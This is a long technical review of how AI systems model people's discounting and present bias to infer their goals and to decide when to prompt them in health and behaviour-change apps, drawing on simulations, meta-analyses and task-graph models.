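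For example, a patient who always skips his shoulder exercises might be rational and want to skip them. He might want to do them but always act against his wants. Or he might want nothing and skip them by reflex. These explanations predict his behaviour as well as the explanation that he values a healthy shoulder, finds the exercises a burden and discounts future benefits, and they are simpler to state. People reject the last two of the three because of what they already know about other people.

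Evans and colleagues build such knowledge into their program. It models every person as someone who tends to choose what seems better to them and who discounts the future in one of a few ways. These assumptions make inference possible, but the program can't detect when someone doesn't fit them.

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. They used behaviour from many similar tasks and learned the model of behaviour and the rewards in separate steps, but ran into serious practical difficulties. According to Chan and colleagues, the approach did only slightly better than assuming that people are noisily rational, and Shah and colleagues attributed this to planning with a neural network, which was less reliable than an exact method.

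An app for exercises can also ask the patient what he wants, which gives it evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann's program didn't have.

### How wrong the model can be

Every model of a person will be somewhat wrong, and even a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for tasks in which actions vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of observed actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred rewards are badly wrong.

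The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. For example, he might be unusually likely to press the pedal with a force of exactly 0.4137. This barely changes his overall behaviour, but if the data happen to contain that action, it can completely change which rewards seem most likely. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

They also prove a more reassuring result under an extra condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further doesn't make the action attractive again. The average squared error in the inferred rewards is then at most a constant times the error in the model of behaviour, given by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the true ones.

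For short-sightedness, Hong and colleagues show that this divergence is at most

2 · A · R · |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)),

where A is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and true discount factors. A better estimate of γ therefore lowers the limit on the error. But the limit can be too high to be useful. With two actions, a largest reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, it is 20. A model that gave a 1% chance to something the person always does would have a divergence of only 4.6.

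In their simulations of short-sighted people, small errors in the model led to only small errors in the inferred rewards. This doesn't contradict Chan and colleagues, because treating a very short-sighted person as noisily rational isn't a small error.

Hong and colleagues also had ten real people try to land a simulated spacecraft. The program had to infer where the landing pad was from how they flew. People misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The program's estimate of the pad's position improved as the researchers made the model more like the participants' behaviour. This test had a known right answer, which is rare with real people. But the participants' mistakes concerned physics rather than patience, and the method assumes that the data identify a single reward, which Skalse and Abate show may not hold.

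### Recent tests on real people

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test, with 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. Standard methods assume that people plan to the end of the task. This method learns one set of rewards and several policies with different planning horizons, then estimates how much weight each person gives each policy in each situation. On the highway, the horizons ranged from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds.

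| | Crossing the road | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Actions predicted correctly, standard method | 55% | 63% |
| Actions predicted correctly, limited foresight | 65% | 72% |
| Correlation between the two methods' inferred rewards | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Correlation between repeated runs of the limited-foresight method | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Assuming limited foresight clearly improved predictions for episodes not used to fit the models, and changed the inferred rewards much less. The rewards inferred by the standard and new methods agreed almost as closely as those from repeated runs of the new method, so standard inference may be good enough for some short tasks even if its model of planning is wrong. But this agreement doesn't show that either method found what the participants wanted, because both could make the same mistake.

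A program that copied people's behaviour, without inferring any rewards, predicted 69% of actions in the crossing task and 79% in the driving task. Wanting accurate predictions is therefore not a good enough reason on its own to infer someone's goals.

Kim and colleagues also compared people's estimated foresight with their questionnaire scores. More anxious people varied their planning distance less (correlation −0.30), but the relationship was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how well people did at the task. These results concern a few seconds of planning in a simulator, and it is unclear whether they apply to exercises that pay off in ten weeks.

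Other recent work studies different reasons why behaviour can mislead. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tries to infer what people fail to notice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on biased people, including that of Evans and colleagues, assumes that the way people choose stays fixed. It tries to infer the goals of someone who is still learning. A patient might skip his exercises at first because he does them badly and feels no improvement. An app that treated those weeks as typical would underestimate how much he wants to recover.

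Tests on real people are still too rare. According to a review by Muslimani and Taylor, cited in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), fewer than half of the algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 for learning rewards from people's preferences were tested on anyone other than their own authors. In the 2026 paper's study with eight participants, people often gave different ratings to performances that earned similar scores, which simulated raters didn't do.

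A good test of models of short-sightedness would give people a goal with a known value and a delayed payoff, such as money for finishing a month of tedious work. Researchers could then check whether a model with discounting infers that value more accurately than one without.

### Whose goal the machine should infer

An app that knew a patient's rewards and discount curve exactly could explain both why he plans on Sunday to exercise and why he skips it on Monday. But that knowledge wouldn't settle the moral question of which choice the app should help him with. Skalse and Abate point out that once a person's preferences change over time, one policy is no longer unambiguously better than another.

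Evans and colleagues compare utilities without discounting, so they say that Alice prefers the café. This method counts every moment equally. Here it matches what Alice wanted when she set out rather than what she wanted at the donut shop's door, but it won't always match what a person wants when making a plan. In Skalse and Abate's gym problem, suppose the benefits of exercise are worth 20 instead of 30. Without discounting, joining and exercising is worth 3. With discounting at k = 1 per step, it is worth −2.33 to the person before he joins, and exercising is worth −6 once he has joined. An app that ignored discounting would push him to do something he wouldn't choose at either moment.

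There are good reasons to favour the patient's Sunday plan over his choice to skip on Monday. On Sunday he can consider the whole course of treatment without an unpleasant session about to start. He may also have asked for the app's help because he expects to waver. If on Tuesday he regrets having skipped, Monday's choice looks even more like a lapse.

The acting self's preferences also deserve weight. On Sunday and Tuesday, he can easily say that Monday's effort is worthwhile, because he doesn't have to make it on those days. By Monday he may also know more, for instance that his shoulder is swollen. An app that always overruled him on Monday would treat pain and new information as weakness of will.

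A reasonable compromise is for the app to take the goal from what the patient says in advance, but let him refuse on the day without justifying himself. The app should also ask him again once he knows what the exercises are like. If he cuts his Sunday plan from five sessions to two after a month of painful exercises, he is still planning in advance and now has better information, so the app should probably accept the lower goal.

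## Deciding when an AI should prompt a person

Even if an app has correctly identified what a patient wants, it still has to decide each day whether to prompt him. It should prompt him when he would otherwise skip a session that a prompt would get him to do, but not when he is about to exercise anyway, because needless messages annoy people.

Nofshin and colleagues decide when an app should prompt a patient using a method they call behaviour model reinforcement learning, which puts one Markov decision process inside another. The patient solves the inner one to choose between exercising and skipping. The outer one belongs to the app and includes the patient as part of its environment. On each step the app can do nothing, raise his γ or lower his burden, and both return to their usual values on the next step. The app doesn't know the usual values at the start and has to infer them from his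 behaviour.

### The chainworld

Nofshin and colleagues model the patient with a "chainworld", a line of states that ends at a healed shoulder. A session moves him one step forward with probability p. If he skips, he may slip back a step or give up, and giving up can bring a small reward. Eleven numbers, including how strongly he responds to each kind of prompt, fully describe a person in the model.

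If he is m steps from the goal and keeps exercising until he gets there, this is worth

V(m) = G · qᵐ − b · (1 − qᵐ) / (1 − γ), with q = γp / (1 − γ(1 − p)),

where G is the value of the goal and b is the burden of a session. The number q is a discount factor for each step of progress instead of each session. If every session brings progress, q equals γ. If γ is 0.9 and only half of the sessions bring progress, q falls to 0.82, because each step then takes two sessions on average.

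The patient compares V(m) with the value of giving up and chooses whichever is higher. V(m) rises as he gets closer to the goal, so he exercises when he is within a threshold distance of it and skips when he is farther away. This fits the goal-gradient hypothesis in psychology, which holds that people become more motivated as they approach a goal.

### Two patients with the same threshold

Carl and Dan are invented patients. Both value recovery at 10 and giving up at 0, and both make progress in every session. Carl is impatient, with a γ of 0.5 and a burden of 1. Dan is much more patient, with a γ of 0.9, but finds the sessions hard, with a burden of 3.

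| Situation | Worth of exercising to Carl | Worth of exercising to Dan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 session from the goal | +4 | +6 |
| 2 sessions | +1 | +2.4 |
| 3 sessions | −0.5 | −0.84 |
| 3 sessions, burden cut by 0.3 | +0.025 | −0.027 |
| 3 sessions, γ raised by 0.05 | −0.19 | +0.016 |
| 4 sessions, γ raised by 0.3 (to at most 1) | +1.14 | −2 |

Without help, Carl and Dan both start only when they are within two sessions of the goal, so an app that just watches them can't tell them apart. But they respond differently to help. Three sessions from the goal, cutting the burden by 0.3 gets Carl to start but not Dan, because it removes 30% of Carl's burden and only 10% of Dan's. A small rise in γ gets Dan to start but not Carl. So Carl, who is impatient, needs lighter work, and Dan, who is overburdened, needs more patience. An app that simply treated the cause of each patient's delay would offer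 the reverse.

The margins at three sessions are tiny, so if Carl and Dan chose with some noise, confusing them would do little harm. Confusing them matters much more at four sessions. A large rise in γ gets Carl to start, but no rise can help Dan, because the total burden of four sessions is 12 for him and recovery is worth only 10 even if he doesn't discount it. His burden would have to fall by at least 1.1 per session. An app could learn which patient it has by trying one kind of help and watching the result.

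The model also makes the odd assumption that people expect the help to last. Carl's burden falls for one session only, but he plans as if all his remaining sessions would be lighter. If he knew that only today's session was lighter, starting would be worth −0.2 to him and he would skip it. His mistake does him no harm, because after one session he is close enough to the goal to continue alone, but a patient further from the goal would have to make the same mistake every day.

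### Three windows

Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best schedule of prompts for anyone in a chainworld has three windows. Far from the goal, the app sends nothing because no available prompt is worth sending, usually because none would get the patient to exercise. In the middle window, a prompt changes his choice, so the app sends one. Close to the goal, he exercises without help, and the app again sends nothing. If the app can cut Carl's burden by only 0.3, the prompting window is a single step, three sessions from the goal.

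In one of the paper's examples, two people have the same γ of 0.1 but different burdens, and each is up to five steps from the goal. For the person with a burden of 2, the app can help only at the last step, by raising γ. For the person with a burden of 0.3, the app lowers the burden at the two farthest steps, can either lower the burden or raise γ at the next two, and does nothing at the last.

The size of the prompting window also depends on how the designer scores the app. In the simulations, the app gains 1 point when the person reaches the goal and loses 50 if he gives up. It loses 1 point for each prompt and half a point for each step without one. With these scores, a long run of prompts is worthwhile if it keeps someone going. If the app lost only 5 points when a patient gave up, it would stop prompting one who needed 20 prompts to recover, even if every one of them would have worked.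 The designer should make that choice openly, because patients who get no prompts can't tell whether the app can't help them or they don't need help.

The chainworld can give the right schedule even if it describes the patient wrongly. Nofshin and colleagues treat two models of a person as equivalent if they lead to the same best schedule of prompts. They prove that any model whose best schedule has three windows is equivalent to some chainworld. The result covers patients who become less likely to quit as they recover, and patients who might drop out suddenly for any of several reasons, such as a new injury. It also covers people for whom prompts backfire, because the best schedule for them is never to prompt.

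The theorem doesn't cover a patient who needs prompts in the first weeks, manages alone for a while, and slackens once the pain has gone. It also shows only that a suitable chainworld exists, not that the app will find it from a few weeks of data. And if the same schedule suits many different people, its success is poor evidence that the app has found the patient's real γ. That weakens the argument that behavioural scientists can learn from the parameters of small models.

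### When the model is wrong

Nofshin and colleagues also tested mismatches that the theorem doesn't cover. They simulated 200 people, each making 15 attempts at a goal, and compared the chainworld planner with five simpler methods, such as always giving the same kind of help. The table shows the app's average score on the sixth attempt for some of these tests. Scores closer to zero are better.

| What the chainworld gets wrong | Mild: chainworld | Mild: best rival | Severe: chainworld | Severe: best rival |
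|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the goal varies | −5.5 | −14.8 | −6.9 | −14.7 |
| Discount factor γ varies | −7.8 | −15.8 | −20.7 | −21.2 |
| Burden varies | −14.5 | −14.4 | −36.0 | −33.4 |
| Person chooses with noise | −7.2 | −16.0 | −24.3 | −23.4 |
| Distance to giving up misjudged | −10.1 | −15.6 | −27.3 | −24.5 |
| Distance to the goal misjudged | −21.2 | −15.6 | −35.8 | −24.5 |

With mild mismatches, the chainworld planner usually lost at most about half as many points as the best rival. With severe mismatches, its advantage often disappeared, but it was clearly worse than a rival only when its estimate of the distance to the goal was wrong. An app that counts completed sessions instead of measuring shoulder strength could easily make that mistake.

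A varying burden hurt every method, even one that knew the person's true parameters. Nofshin and colleagues conclude that apps should model burden especially well, for example by recording mood. The advice is sensible, but the test exaggerates the difference between the effects of varying the burden and varying the value of the goal. In the mild version, both varied by up to 0.5 in either direction, which is at most a tenth of the goal's value (5 to 15) but at least half of the burden (0.2 to 1).

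The tests were generous in other ways. The reported results include only simulated people who could reach the goal with the best possible prompts. Raising γ meant adding 0.3, and lowering the burden meant subtracting 0.4, enough to remove it entirely for about a quarter of the people in the main simulations. Each test changed one assumption at a time, and prompts never lost their effect through repetition, a problem researchers have studied in digital health for years.

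### An exponential model of a hyperbolic person

These simulated people all discount exponentially. Moore and colleagues asked what happens if the person discounts hyperbolically but the app still plans with a constant γ. In their model, a person can pursue a distant goal or settle for a nearer "distractor", such as watching television. The app can prompt him to be more far-sighted, for instance by reminding him that the exercises will get him back to his favourite sport. Moore and colleagues consider a missed prompt worse than a needless one, because it can keep the person from reaching his goal.

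One proposal is to model the person as an exponential discounter with discount factor γ = 1/(1+k), where k is the person's hyperbolic discount rate. A hyperbolic discounter multiplies the value of a reward by γ for the first step of delay and discounts it less for each later step. An exponential discounter multiplies it by γ at every step, so the model never gives a distant goal more weight, relative to a nearer distractor, than the real person does. Whenever the person would choose the distractor, the model predicts that choice, and the app can prompt them.

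A more established conversion is exp(−k), called the "mean hazard rate". It is based on Sozou's account of discounting as risk, but replaces the unknown risk with its average. Because exp(−k) is always lower than 1/(1+k), an AI that uses it also never misses a needed prompt, but it gives more needless ones.

Suppose k is 0.4 per step, a goal worth 1 is four steps away, and a distractor worth 0.33 is one step away. Moore and colleagues don't discount the first step, so the goal is delayed by three steps and the distractor by none.

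| Model of the person | Value of the goal now | Predicted choice | What the app does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.4 (the truth) | 0.455 | Goal | Stays silent |
| γ = 1/(1+k) = 0.714 | 0.364 | Goal | Stays silent |
| γ = exp(−k) = 0.670 | 0.301 | Distractor | Sends a needless prompt |

If the distractor were worth 0.4, both exponential models would lead to a needless prompt. If it were worth 0.5, the person really would choose it, and both models would lead to a prompt he needs.

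An app that had data on both distances could do better still by using a γ of 0.769, which gives exactly the right value for the goal. The advantage of 1/(1+k) is that it requires no map of the task, but it does require an estimate of k, and the guarantee fails if that estimate is too low. If the app used an estimate of 0.1, it would calculate the goal's value as 0.75, predict that the person would resist a distractor worth 0.5, and fail to prompt him before he gave in.

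The proof assumes that the result of each action is certain, that the person chooses without noise and that no step has a burden. It also assumes that the app predicts a prompt will remove his discounting completely. Otherwise, the app might detect that he needs help but not prompt him because it predicts that the prompt will fail.

### Why the more accurate model did worse

Moore and colleagues relaxed these assumptions in simulations of 1,000 random tasks, each with 8 to 20 states and a person who discounted hyperbolically, with k between 0.1 and 5 per step. The app had to learn from experience where each action led. It planned with either a constant γ or an approximation to the true hyperbolic curve that averages the results from many values of γ.

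The planner with a constant γ did better than the hyperbolic planner, even though the hyperbolic planner had the person's true k and predicted more accurately how much he valued each option. The hyperbolic planner's remaining errors more often led it to predict that he would reach the goal alone, so it missed more of the prompts he needed. When Moore and colleagues gave it a correct map of the task, it did as well as the best possible planner. Its weakness was therefore its sensitivity to mistakes in the map, and averaging over more values of γ didn't fix this.

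Setting γ to 1/(1+k) also did better on average than setting it to exp(−k), with fewer needless prompts. The mean hazard rate led to a needless prompt in about 7.5% of cases, compared with 80% for an app that prompted at every step. The advantage of 1/(1+k) grew with k, and at the lowest values of k, exp(−k) did slightly better. An app that learned γ from behaviour did worse than one using the fixed value when the goal was close, but the gap closed as the goal got further away. Moore and colleagues suggest starting from 1/(1+k) and adjusting it as data come in.

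This is good evidence that an app can do well with the wrong discount curve, but weaker evidence that using the hyperbolic curve makes it do worse. The planners with a fixed γ also assumed that prompts work perfectly, while the hyperbolic planner used their true, smaller effect. Both a low γ and the assumption that prompts work perfectly push an app towards prompting. Every simulated attempt also began at a point where the best policy was to prompt, so failing to prompt hurt a planner's results. A hyperbolic planner that also assumed perfect prompts might have done just as well, but Moore and colleagues don't report testing one.

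### Heading off a change of mind

Moore and colleagues left preference reversal out of their model because it would require the person to make a new plan at each step. Suppose the same person, with a k of 0.4, faces a distractor worth 0.5. Two steps before he reaches the point in the table, the goal is worth 0.333 to him and the distractor 0.278, so he intends to go for the goal. Two steps later they are worth 0.455 and 0.5, and he gives in. With a γ of 0.714, the app's model predicts that he will prefer the distractor at both moments, so the app would prompt him early, when he doesn't need it, and again when he does. It would also miss the chance to offer him a commitment at the early moment, when he would still agree to one.

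To plan around a person's change of mind, an AI needs a model that can predict it. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) adds an AI driver to Evans and colleagues' neighbourhood of donut shops and cafés. A passenger asks the car to take him to a vegan restaurant. If it takes the shortest route, he sees the donut shop, takes the wheel and stops there. If the car's model predicts this, the car can propose a detour that is two steps longer and avoids the shop.

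The passenger can always override the car, but doing so takes effort. He overrides only if the value he would lose by accepting the car's choice, judged by his own discounted values, is greater than the value he places on avoiding that effort. With the earlier invented numbers, the short route to the café is worth 1.86 to Alice when she sets out, and the long route is worth 1.42. She would accept the detour if avoiding the effort of taking the wheel were worth more to her than the difference of 0.44.

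In simulations, the AI steered people to better choices when overriding it took enough effort. This doesn't require changing anyone's γ, but it works partly because objecting takes effort. If a car took a longer route to avoid a donut shop without telling the passenger why, it would be using his dislike of effort against a choice he might defend. The detour would be much easier to justify if he had asked in advance to avoid the shop. Similarly, Nofshin and colleagues say that an AI should prompt only people who already have a long-term goal, and that it must not change that goal.

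### How short-sighted the simulated people are

The table compares the simulated discount rates with the average values of k that Kirby and colleagues found with their money questionnaire, converted for steps of one day and 30 days.

| | Step of a day | Step of a month |
|---|---|---|
| Measured k, people who don't use drugs | 0.013 | 0.39 |
| Measured k, heroin users | 0.025 | 0.75 |
| k in Moore and colleagues' simulations | 0.1 to 5 | 0.1 to 5 |
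| Measured k turned into γ by 1/(1+k), people who don't use drugs | 0.987 | 0.72 |
| The same, heroin users | 0.976 | 0.57 |
| γ in Nofshin and colleagues' two examples | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If a step is a day, which suits an exercise app, even the most patient person in Moore and colleagues' simulations has a k four times the average for heroin users. If a step is a month, the measured averages fall inside the simulated range, but only about one in eight simulated people has a k below the heroin users' average. A γ of 0.1 is extreme whether a step is a day or a month. Present bias about work doesn't make it plausible, because even Reddinger's unusually low β of 0.28 is well above 0.1.

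With a daily k of 0.013, the two exponential conversions agree to three decimal places, so the choice between them hardly matters. Both still give too little weight to distant goals. A reward 70 days away keeps 52% of its value under hyperbolic discounting but about 40% under either constant γ, so an app using either γ would send some needless prompts. Moore and colleagues say that people with a low k are unlikely to need help with distant goals. Yet if each time step is a day, most people measured with this questionnaire would count as having a low k, and many patients do skip their exercises.

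Burden may explain more of this than impatience does. Suppose a patient values a healed shoulder at 10 and needs 70 daily sessions, each of which brings progress. With a daily discount factor γ of 0.987, he will start if the burden of each session is below about 0.087. If he didn't discount at all, he would accept a burden of up to 0.143. Raising his γ can help only if his burden is between those two figures. If it is above 0.143, he needs lighter sessions, however patient he is.

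### Whether a prompt can make people more patient

Most of the evidence that prompts can raise γ comes from experiments in which people practise episodic future thinking before they choose. *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking* (Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit) pooled 174 results from 48 articles on choices about money or health. The average effect was 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.55), so the average person who imagined the future chose more patiently than about 67% of people in the comparison groups. About 16% of the results were unpublished, and the effect remained after correction for publication bias. *A meta-analysis of the effects of episodic future thinking on delay discounting* (2022) found a similar average of 0.52 across 47 studies.

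These effects are real but probably much smaller than the 0.3 rise in γ in Nofshin and colleagues' simulations. Translating them into γ requires an assumption about how much people differ. If the natural logarithm of k has a standard deviation of 1, an effect of 0.44 cuts k by about a third. For someone with the average monthly k of 0.39, that raises the equivalent γ from 0.72 to 0.80 with monthly steps, or from 0.987 to 0.992 with daily steps.

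What people imagine makes a large difference. In the 2022 meta-analysis, the effect was 0.64 when the events were positive, 0.28 when the instructions didn't specify, and −0.03 when they were neutral or negative. Rösch and colleagues also found stronger effects for events that were positive, vivid or related to the choice. So an app should probably ask the patient to picture swimming with his children in the summer rather than what his shoulder will be like if he neglects it. However, an experiment by Lin and Epstein found no significant difference between neutral and positive events.

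The events also need to lie in the future. *Putting prospection into practice* (Brown and Stein, 2022) describes an experiment with 94 female students in which those who imagined future events discounted less than those who recalled past ones. Students who imagined future events involving food also ate fewer calories than those who recalled past events involving food. *A fragile effect* (Duff, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on recalling past episodes. In one, memories reduced discounting on one common measure but not on another, and in the last, they didn't reduce it relative to the other conditions. Reminding a patient how good he felt after last week's session may therefore reduce his discounting less than getting him to imagine next summer.

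The size of future thinking's effect on discounting depends partly on the comparison group. Many experiments ask that group to recall recent events. O'Donnell, Hollis-Hansen and Epstein (2018) did this in *Mix and Match*, with 160 participants, and future thinking still reduced discounting. Hollis-Hansen, O'Donnell and colleagues (2019), in *Improvements in episodic future thinking methodology*, point out that recalling the past can prompt people to think about the future, which would make the comparison less clear. Participants might also guess what the researchers hope to find, but Rösch and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the effect.

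Researchers disagree about why imagining the future makes people more patient. Kinley (2024) argues from several experiments that the obvious explanation, that it lets people feel some of the future's value now, may not be the best one. Rösch and colleagues report that people with amnesia have trouble imagining future episodes and get no benefit from the technique, but that without it they don't discount more steeply than other people. So people don't seem to need vivid images of the future to be patient, though such images can make them more so.

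In the chainworld, a prompt raises γ, but if it instead makes recovery seem more valuable, it raises G. Doubling G doubles the pull of the goal at any distance, whereas raising γ from 0.5 to 0.6 strengthens that pull by 20% one step away and by 73% three steps away. An app built on the wrong explanation would send its prompts at the wrong stage of recovery.

### From patience to health

Choosing more patiently in an experiment doesn't guarantee better health. *Episodic future thinking improves intertemporal choice and food choice* (Colton, Connors and colleagues, 2024) reports benefits for people with higher weight. *Episodic future thinking modulates delay discounting in individuals with problematic substance use* (Chen, Wang and Fan, 2026) concludes that the technique can reduce both discounting and substance use, but suggests that future studies pay more attention to sample size and to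 participants' other mental disorders.

A 24-week randomised trial in people with type 2 diabetes, run entirely online, was less encouraging. All 90 participants got education, coaching and tools for tracking their own health, and 46 also practised episodic future thinking. The practice reduced discounting more than the control condition did, but had no overall effect on weight or on HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. Participants also engaged with it less as the trial went on. Syfrah (2022), a website that reproduces trial registrations, lists what appears to be the same trial, with a completion date of April 2025. According to that record, the staff who measured weight and blood sugar didn't know who was in which group.

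With only 90 people, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and the coaching may have left little for the extra practice to add. Still, the trial separates two claims that the simulations combine. Prompts made people more patient, but this did not noticeably improve their health. The falling engagement also suggests that repeated prompts may lose their effect, a possibility the chainworld leaves out.

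Some evidence suggests that the effect can outlast the prompt. In a six-month weight-loss programme for people with prediabetes, those trained in future thinking discounted less even when they weren't cued to imagine the future before choosing, though the statistical evidence was weaker than with cues. If this result holds up, the chainworld's assumption that γ returns to normal on the next step is too pessimistic, and an app might do better to train people early than to prompt them every day.

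Researchers have also built models of short-sighted people for weight-loss programmes. Moore and colleagues list work by Aswani and by Mintz among the studies that estimate a fixed γ from a batch of existing data. In *Behavioral Analytics for Myopic Agents*, Mintz, Aswani and colleagues (2017) used such a model to choose personal incentives in a clinically supervised programme, and updated it regularly as each participant's data came in. They compared this approach with simpler rules that also adapted over time.

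The main measure of success was how many people lost at least 5% of their body weight. This is better than measuring how well the model predicts behaviour, because it means judging the programme by its results. The amount of weight the others lost was also used to see who got the clinic visits. A clinic with a limited number of visits has to choose between concentrating on people close to the 5% mark and helping those further away, a choice that doesn't arise in a chainworld with one patient. But the participants were again simulated, so the comparison can't show how real people would respond to the incentives.

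Tests of the chainworld on real people began more recently. Nofshin (2024), in *Leveraging Interpretable Human Models to Personalize AI interventions for Behavior Change*, described a flashcard app in development, where success meant completing a target number of study sessions each week. By 2025, Nofshin was running a study on language learning, which is also hard at first and pays off later, and for which participants are easy to recruit. Whether users meet a weekly target would show whether the help works, but finding out whether the planner's timing adds anything would require a comparison with the same prompts sent at random times.

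## Setting goals and rewards for people who may give up

The planners described so far try to change the patient's γ or burden. An app, a teacher or an employer can often change the task instead, by setting a different target, adding a deadline or splitting one large reward into several small ones. To choose well, they need to predict when someone with present bias will put off the work or abandon it.

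### Projects as maps

Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, represent a project as a task graph, in which points are stages of the project and one-way arrows between them are pieces of work, each with a cost. At every point, a naive person with present bias takes the first step of whichever route to the goal seems to have the lowest total cost. The person counts that step at its full cost and discounts all later steps equally, since δ is set to 1.

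In one of their examples, a person with a β of 0.5 can take three routes:

| Costs along the route | True total | Total as he sees it at the start | What remains, as he sees it after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 | |
| 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 | 10 |

He sets off on the second route. The third route begins with the same step, and after he takes it, the third seems to need less effort, so he switches. He spends 26 units of effort in total, when he could have spent 20.

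The waste can grow exponentially with the number of points in the graph, as it did for the naive person whose job cost 10% more each week. With a β of 0.5, he would keep waiting even if the cost rose by 90% a day, and a job that first cost 1 would cost 613 after ten delays. Kleinberg and Oren also prove a converse, that any large task graph with waste on this scale must contain a similar long chain of stages, each with its own way to the goal. A designer who wants to prevent the worst losses should therefore look for work that people can repeatedly postpone at a rising cost.

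The designer doesn't need to know each person's β exactly. Kleinberg and Oren prove that the number of different routes people follow, across all possible values of β, is at most the number of arrows in the graph. In a plan with 20 arrows, people therefore fall into at most 20 groups by route.

### Removing options

Taking away an option can help someone with present bias. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student who must complete two projects in a three-week course. Her effort cost for a week is 1 if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Passing is worth 16, which she counts as 8 because her β is 0.5.

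At the start, she plans to do one project in week 2 and one in week 3. In week 2, keeping to this plan seems to cost 4 + 2 = 6, while leaving both projects to week 3 seems to cost 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so she waits. In week 3, the two projects cost 9, which is more than 8, so she drops out. If the teacher requires one project by the end of week 2, she does one that week and the other in week 3, and passes. The model leaves out the benefit of being able to wait for a quieter week, which a real deadline can take away.

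Removing an option can also backfire, even if the person would never have used it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another course is also worth 16 and takes 3 units of effort to begin. A student with a β of 0.5 can then take an intensive version, which requires 8 units and then 1, or a gentle version, which requires 4 and then 7. He enrols because he expects to take the intensive version, so the course seems to require 7.5 units of effort for a reward of 8. Once enrolled, he finds the intensive version too hard, takes the gentle one and finishes. If the school offered only the gentle version, the course would seem to require 8.5 units and he would never enrol.

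Kleinberg and Oren accept that a designer could use this effect to deceive people, but they also give a more benign example. Someone takes up the violin, wrongly believing she will put in the work to become a concert violinist, and still gets a lot out of playing casually.

Splitting a task into steps can help many people at once. Suppose a task costs 75, the reward is 100, and β is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population. If the task comes in one piece, only the 25% of people with a β of at least 0.75 do it. If the designer splits it into a step costing 25 followed by one costing 50, half finish, and nobody quits after the first step. With four well-chosen steps, 71% finish. The gain depends on how many people have a low β, though. If everyone's β were between 0.8 and 0.93, where most estimates for work lie, everyone would do this task even in one piece.

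Later work, including *How to Guide a Present-Biased Agent* by Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, still uses task graphs. But finding the best places for intermediate rewards on a graph is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

### A target, a deadline and one reward

In *Analytically Tractable Models for Decision Making under Present Bias*, Akagi, Marumo and Kurashima avoid this difficulty by considering only tasks in which a person builds up progress towards a target, such as 30 hours of exercise in a month. He gets a reward R if he reaches the target by the deadline and nothing otherwise. Making progress e in one period has a convex effort cost of e to the power p, with p above 1. The 2024 version fixes δ at 1, as most work on task graphs does. Akagi and Kurashima extended the model to any δ in 2026.

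Two periods are enough to see how it works. Suppose effort is squared, the reward is 100 and β is 0.5. If the target is θ, the person chooses his first period's work, e, to minimise

e² + βδ(θ − e)².

The best choice is e = θ · βδ / (1 + βδ), which is a third of the target if δ = 1. He starts only if the whole plan seems worth the reward, which requires

θ² ≤ δ(1 + βδ) · R.

In the second period, he faces the rest of the work at its full cost, while the reward is still one step away and therefore worth only βδR to him. He finishes only if

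θ² ≤ βδ(1 + βδ)² · R.

| | δ = 1 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest target he will start on | 12.2 | 11.4 |
| Highest target he will complete | 10.6 | 9.7 |
| Work he does if the target is 10.6 | 10.6 | 3.3 |

A designer who assumes δ = 1 would set the target at 10.6. If the person's δ is 0.9, that person would do about a third of the work, quit and get nothing. With a target of 9.7, the same person would do almost three times as much work and collect the reward.

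The model also has a simple solution for longer tasks. With squared effort and δ = 1, a person with m periods left after the current one does a share β/(m + β) of the remaining work now. Over ten days, someone without present bias (β = 1) does a tenth of the work each day. Someone with a β of 0.5 does 5% on the first day and, if he hasn't given up by then, has 28% left to do on the last.

### Who gives up halfway

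People who discount exponentially never quit midway in this model, because they stick to their plans. Akagi and Kurashima prove that people with present bias will abandon some tasks partway through if their β is below a threshold that depends on δ, and none if it is above. In the two-period example, the threshold is 0.62 if δ = 1 and 0.64 if δ = 0.9, so a lower δ makes quitting possible for more people.

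The threshold also depends on how steeply effort costs rise. If costs are nearly linear, catching up at the end seems to take little extra effort, so the threshold is close to 1 and almost anyone with present bias may delay and then quit. If δ = 1, a β below about 0.37 is low enough for a person to quit at any value of p.

These thresholds are low compared with measured values of β. The average participant in the Berkeley work experiment had a β of 0.89, a p of 1.59 and a δ of about 1. With that p and δ, the formulas give a threshold below 0.75 for any deadline, so this person would never quit halfway. Individual estimates varied widely, and some people probably do fall below the threshold. But if many ordinary people abandon projects, the cause may be something the model leaves out, such as a task that turns out to be harder than expected.

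### How often to give a reward

A designer with a fixed budget can pay it all at the end or split the task into stages, each with its own target and reward. In the two-period example with δ = 1, splitting the 100 into two rewards of 50 gets 5 units of work in each period. The total of 10 is slightly less than the 10.6 from a single reward. If δ is 0.8, splitting gets slightly more work than a single reward, 8.94 units compared with 8.85.

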